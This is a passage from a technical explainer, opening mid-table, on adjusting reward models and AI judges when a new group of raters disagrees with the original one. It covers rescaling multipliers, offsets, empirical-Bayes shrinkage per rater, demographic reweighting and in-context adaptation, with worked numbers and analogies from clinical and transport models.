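| Separate multipliers by domain or rater | Within each domain or rater, the adjusted gaps are wrong only in scale | A refitted model predicts held-out labels better |
| Refitting the model | There are enough labels to relearn tastes | A simpler adjustment predicts held-out labels better |

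An offset adds a fixed amount to the gap when the two responses differ on a feature such as length. A plain constant would be little use here because, if the responses appear in random order, it measures only a preference for whichever comes first.

### One multiplier on all gaps

Suppose the model gives a win probability of 80% on a set of pairs, but the new raters pick the predicted winner only 70% of the time. The log-odds are 1.39 for 80% and 0.85 for 70%, so the developer multiplies every gap by 0.85/1.39 = 0.61. This lowers the log-odds of a 95% prediction from 2.94 to 1.80, which is a probability of 86%. If the new raters have labeled pairs across the range of predictions, the developer can estimate the multiplier with a logistic regression. The multiplier is the calibration slope used earlier as a diagnostic.

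The pairs predicted at 95% can also test whether the new raters are less consistent than the old ones, or equally consistent but reversing a sixth of their labels by mistake. The 80% pairs come out at 70% in both cases, but the 95% pairs come out at 86% if the raters are less consistent and 80% if they reverse labels. About 330 labels on the 95% pairs would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

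A positive multiplier doesn't change the order of the responses, so it matters only for uses that depend on the size of the gaps, such as score cutoffs and policy training. In policy training, multiplying all the gaps by 0.61 gives the same optimum as multiplying the KL penalty by 1.64. The multiplier also doesn't change the ratios between gaps on different prompts, so even one that matches the new group's choices doesn't turn gaps into preference strengths.

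Rescaling can help a lot when the only problem is overconfidence. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested models that sort online comments into three levels of cyberbullying severity. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 against the actual split of annotators' labels. Recalibration lowered this to 0.182, even though it was fitted to majority labels, and a more flexible version reached 0.164. The annotators belonged to the same population throughout, so differences in taste between groups did not affect the results.

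### When the new group reverses some preferences

Now suppose the new raters make no more mistakes than the old ones but have the opposite preference on a sixth of the pairs. The average is again 70%, and the best multiplier is again 0.61.

| | Share of pairs | New raters' actual rate | Original prediction | After multiplying by 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 5/6 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
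| Reversed preference | 1/6 | 20% | 80% | 70% |

The multiplier corrects the average but makes the predictions worse on five pairs out of six. The model still predicts the wrong winner on every reversed pair. The mean squared error against the true rates falls only from 0.06 to 0.05.

A standard calibration check, which groups pairs by predicted probability, would find nothing wrong with these predictions. Having two of the new raters label each pair would expose the problem. If the true rate were 70% on every pair, two raters would agree 58% of the time, but in this mixture they agree 68% of the time. About 180 pairs are usually enough to tell. (The old model was not exactly right about every pair for the old raters either, so it's worth comparing the result with the old raters' agreement on similar pairs.)

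The developer then has to find out what the reversed pairs have in common. Suppose the new raters pick the predicted winner 95% of the time when it is the shorter response and 45% of the time when it is the longer one. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the average is again 70%. A regression with a term for length gives a multiplier of 0.99 and an offset of 1.57 in favor of the shorter response, which means the new raters are about as consistent as the old ones but prefer shorter responses.

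A likelihood-ratio test can show whether the offset is needed. The test statistic is twice the increase in the labels' log-likelihood from adding the offset. Since the offset is one extra parameter, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In this example, 100 labels would give a value of about 34.

A judge can also be underconfident in one domain and overconfident in another. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a language model using an AI judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The judge was slightly underconfident over the whole training set but overconfident on hard problems, where its average estimate was 0.28 and only 17% of the answers were correct. A single correction fitted to the whole set would have made its estimates on hard problems worse. The paper's remedy is to recalibrate on about 100 labeled answers to hard problems.

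### Choosing how much to change

Refitting always matches the fresh labels best, but it can do worse on the next ones. Medical statisticians also have to choose how much to change a risk model when they take it to a new hospital. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction models* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule for this. Statisticians first test refitting against the original model, and keep the original if refitting is not significantly better. Otherwise, they compare refitting with the smallest adjustment, then the next smallest, and choose the first one that refitting does not significantly beat. This keeps the chance of an unnecessary update close to 5%, whereas testing each adjustment separately against the original would raise it.

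One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is harmless. Its developers fitted it to hospital patients, 20% of whom had harmless cancers. In a screening program with 278 men, 49% did, so the model's predictions were far too low. Its calibration slope was 1.01, so the predictors had about the right overall effect and only the constant needed changing. Refitting all seven coefficients made the predictions too extreme, with an estimated slope in new patients of 0.86, or 0.76 when only the first 100 men were used. The rule correctly selected the update that changes only the constant.

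In another example, a model of deaths after brain injury was built on 2,259 trial patients and applied to 822 patients in a survey. The rule chose refitting with all the survey data, but usually kept or rescaled the original model with only a small part of it. Refitting helped only slightly. The chance that the model gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived rose from 84% to 85%. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, similarly recommends simple recalibration for small differences between populations and revision for larger ones.

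A developer can apply the rule to multipliers and offsets with little change. Refitting a reward model is harder to judge, because the standard tests assume far more labels than coefficients. Vergouwe and colleagues' smallest samples had five cases of the outcome per coefficient. At that ratio, the 4,096 weights of a LLaMA-sized linear head would need about 41,000 labels. Penalizing departures from the old weights reduces the number of labels needed, but the developer then has to compare the refitted model with the simpler adjustments on held-out labels.

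### How many labels a multiplier needs

With pairs predicted at 80%, 100 fresh labels give a multiplier of 0.61 with a 95% margin of error of 0.31. This is enough to show that the gaps are too wide, but not to tell how much too wide. The margin falls to 0.15 with 400 labels and 0.10 with 1,000. Ten domains at 400 labels each require 4,000 labels. These margins assume independent labels, so 400 labels from 100 people are more useful than 400 from four.

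When a domain or rater has few labels, the developer can pull its multiplier toward the average. The standard weight on the domain's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true multipliers across domains and V is the squared standard error of this domain's estimate. Suppose multipliers average 0.6 and vary between domains with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one domain's labels give 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2. Then ω is one half, and the developer uses 0.4. Statisticians call this empirical-Bayes shrinkage, because the data also supply the average and τ².

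### Calibrating individual raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this shrinkage to individual raters. The method predicts the score a person will give a response, on PRISM's scale from 0 to 100, by

score = αⱼ · reward + βⱼ,

where αⱼ is rater j's slope and βⱼ is the rater's baseline. It fits both numbers to some of the rater's scores and shrinks them toward the population's values. The reward model itself, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, stays the same.

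The tests covered 1,394 PRISM participants and measured the typical error on scores that the method had not used.

| Adjustment | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and baseline for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate fits, shrunk toward the population | 23.33 |

The shrunk fits reduced the error by 8.6% relative to a single fit for everyone. The reduction was 7.6% when Raj predicted each person's later scores from earlier ones, and 5.9% when the test scores came from conversations left out of the fitting. On that last test, a competing method that assigns people to learned types reduced the error by 8.1%.

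Shrinking only the baselines reduced the error by 7.5%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. A rater's baseline cancels in a reward gap, so most of this improvement does not carry over to gaps. The method still improved the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7% on average, but the median pair hardly changed.

Ranking accuracy was 68.34% with and without the personal adjustment, because a positive slope preserves the order of responses. So PEBS can't correct the reversed pairs described above, even though it fits every rater separately.

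Raj estimates that baselines vary between raters with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and that a rater's individual scores scatter around the prediction by about 23.5 points. A person's own baseline therefore gets about half the weight after five ratings and four fifths after 20. In the tests, the shrunk fit began to beat the population fit at five ratings per person, while a separate fit without shrinkage needed 20 to match the population fit. Raj recommends using the population's values for anyone with fewer than five ratings.

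The shrunk fit made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It pulls raters with few ratings most strongly toward the average, so if an underrepresented group has contributed little data, the fit shrinks its members' real differences the most. Raj recommends a separate audit for such raters when unusual views matter to the decision.

How well the method works also depends on the reward model. In one set of tests, Raj treated HelpSteer2's ratings of five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they came from five raters. With models trained to predict coherence, the adjustment cut the error by 42% for Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The last two models gave nearly the same score to many responses, which left little to rescale. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so this comparison doesn't test differences between them. On PRISM, which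 has an ID for each rater, the method helped with all three reward models tried. The method's failure on MultiPref, where people graded comparisons instead of scoring single responses, is more relevant to reward gaps. Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement there, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

### Reweighting by demographic group

A cheaper approach is to reweight the existing labels so that the raters' demographics, such as age and gender, match those of the new population. Suppose 80% of raters under 55 prefer response a, as do 60% of older raters. If 70% of the pool is under 55, a wins 74% of the time. For a population split equally between the two age groups, reweighting predicts 70%.

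Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, state that this kind of correction assumes people with the same characteristics respond alike in both populations, though the mix of characteristics may differ. If only 60% of younger and 40% of older people in the new country prefer a, the true rate is 50%, and reweighting is off by 20 points. A modest number of new labels from each age group would reveal the error.

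Raj tested whether six characteristics of PRISM participants could predict their slopes and baselines: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and baseline remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. If men and women are equally common, that corresponds to a difference of about 3 points between their average baselines, while people of the same gender differ by about 11 points. Raising the share of women from 50% to 70% would move the average baseline by only about 0.6 points, and this shift would not affect gaps, because baselines cancel in them.

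So reweighting by demographic group is a poor way to correct the scale of reward gaps. The result also casts some doubt on the differences in λ by age and country that Liu, Lu and Sun estimated from PRISM, although a slope in rating points is not quite the same as λ. The result doesn't show that demographic groups like the same responses, since two groups can use the rating scale identically and still favor opposite answers about religion. In that case the developer needs labels on those answers.

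### Teaching an AI judge a population's vote shares

Developers who use AI judges have the same choice between rescaling and retraining. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small judges to predict what share of a population prefers each response. They had a budget of 50,000 labels and spent it in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and taught the judge to state the observed share. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one label each, and rewarded the judge with

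1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 or 0, depending on which response won.

A single label doesn't show what share of people prefer a response, but this reward is highest on average when the judge states the true share. If 70% of people prefer a response, the average squared-error penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 when the judge states 0.7, compared with 0.30 when it states 1.

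The simplest alternative is temperature scaling, which divides the judge's log-odds by one number, just as a multiplier rescales reward gaps. The table gives the judge's agreement with the majority and the mean squared error in the predicted share.

| | Gemma-2-9B error | Gemma-2-9B agreement | Qwen-2.5-7B error | Qwen-2.5-7B agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.178 | 73.8% |
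| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced the error by 81% as much as reinforcement learning did for Gemma and 68% as much for Qwen. On Gemma, it also had the lower calibration error, 0.083 against 0.088. But retraining corrected some of the judge's verdicts, which temperature scaling does not change. Retraining also made Gemma less sensitive to the order of the responses. The judge gave the same verdict after a swap on 89% of pairs, up from 80%, and temperature scaling had no effect on this share.

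Li and colleagues conclude that many prompts with one label each are a better use of the budget than fewer prompts with ten. That may be right, but the experiment also used a different training method for each dataset, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the method.

The larger problem is that the target population was another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which supplied all the labels while playing randomly chosen personas. These personas may disagree on different pairs than real people would, and their labels probably contain fewer reversals that the judge could not have predicted. On a separate set labeled by three people per pair, the retrained Gemma agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This tests its verdicts against human ones, but not its predicted shares.

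### Moving choice models between cities

Transport planners have reused models in this way since the late 1970s, because surveying travelers in every city is expensive. Their models have the same logistic form as a reward model. They use a weighted sum of cost, travel time and other attributes, plus a constant for each mode of travel, to predict whether someone will drive, cycle or take a bus.

Rossi and Bhat (2014), in *Guide for Travel Model Transfer*, describe several ways to adapt such a model, written for the US Federal Highway Administration. The planner can use the old model as it is, or re-estimate only its scale and constants:

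new utility = new constant + scale × (old weighted sum).

This keeps the relative importance of cost and time, just as a single multiplier keeps the ratios between reward gaps. A third method averages the old coefficients with ones from a small local sample, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. If the old data are still available, the planner can also fit one model to both cities' data that shares some coefficients between them. Rossi and Bhat found mixed evidence on whether models transfer, and no type of situation in which they clearly do. Updating with local data helped in most studies that tried it.

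In *Assessing the spatial transferability of mode choice models*, Kavta, Bösehans and colleagues (2024) applied a model fitted in Amsterdam to commuters in Manchester. They had asked about 350 people in each city to choose six times between their usual way to work and a shared electric car or bike. Their index of fit to individual choices is 1 for a model fitted in Manchester and 0 for one that uses only the overall share of each mode.

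| Adjustment | Fit to individual choices | Error in overall shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 3.18 |
| New scale | 0.72 | 2.87 |
| New scale and constants | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Replacing only the constants cut the error in overall shares to 0.14 but barely improved the fit to individual choices. A developer who checks only the average win rate in a new population could likewise miss poor predictions of individual choices. These figures are for a model that lets tastes vary between people. A simpler model without that variation scored −0.3 when transferred unchanged, meaning it predicted individual choices less well than using the overall shares as the prediction for everyone.

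The new scale was below 1, so it shrank the Amsterdam coefficient for the cost of a shared bike from −0.47 to −0.27. Yet when Kavta and colleagues fitted a model to Manchester alone, that coefficient was −1.35, so people there cared more about cost than people in Amsterdam did. The scale was probably low because other preferences were reversed. For example, being 35 or younger made people more likely to choose a shared car in Amsterdam but less likely in Manchester. A single scale can limit the damage from a coefficient with the wrong sign only by shrinking all the coefficients, including those that should grow. In a reward model, a multiplier of 0.61 could hide stronger preferences in the same way.

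### Adapting to one person from a few choices

The newest methods are designed to skip the fitting step. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer on data from many people with different tastes, so that it learns to infer a person's tastes from examples. The transformer then takes a few of a new person's choices as input and predicts the next one, with no change to its weights.

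Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this model stays wrong about some people, however many of their choices it is given. The model averages the person's choices and applies a fixed linear rule to the result, but the average levels off as preferences grow stronger. Suppose every pair differs by one unit of a single feature, and a person's log-odds of choosing more of it are θ. The average choice, coded as +1 or −1, is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 at θ = 1 and 0.96 at θ = 4. A linear rule that is right at θ = 1 multiplies the average by 2.16, so it estimates θ = 4 as 2.1 and predicts an 89% chance of choosing more of the feature when the true chance is 98%.

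The paper concludes that adapting from choices alone is impossible even for more expressive transformers, but its proof covers only the linear rule. In this example, an ordinary logistic regression would recover θ from enough choices. The practical question is how well a model can do with only a few choices.

The proposed remedy is to add response times. In the drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly proportional to θ, so a linear rule is enough. In simulations, a GPT-2 model given only choices was right 92.5% of the time about people like those in its training data and 69.4% of the time about people with different tastes. Adding response times changed these figures to 90.5% and 87.5%. The simulated times came from the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes.

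Real data gave smaller gains. In an experiment with 42 people choosing between gambles over snacks, the accuracy for people held out as a new type was:

| Examples from the new person | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Even these figures depend on more than 16 choices, because the model's inputs also included each person's own ratings of the snacks, collected beforehand. Those ratings already contained much of the information about what the person liked, and a developer adapting a reward model to a new user usually doesn't have them. The tests also measured only how often the model picked the right winner, not whether its win probabilities were accurate enough to set the size of a reward gap.
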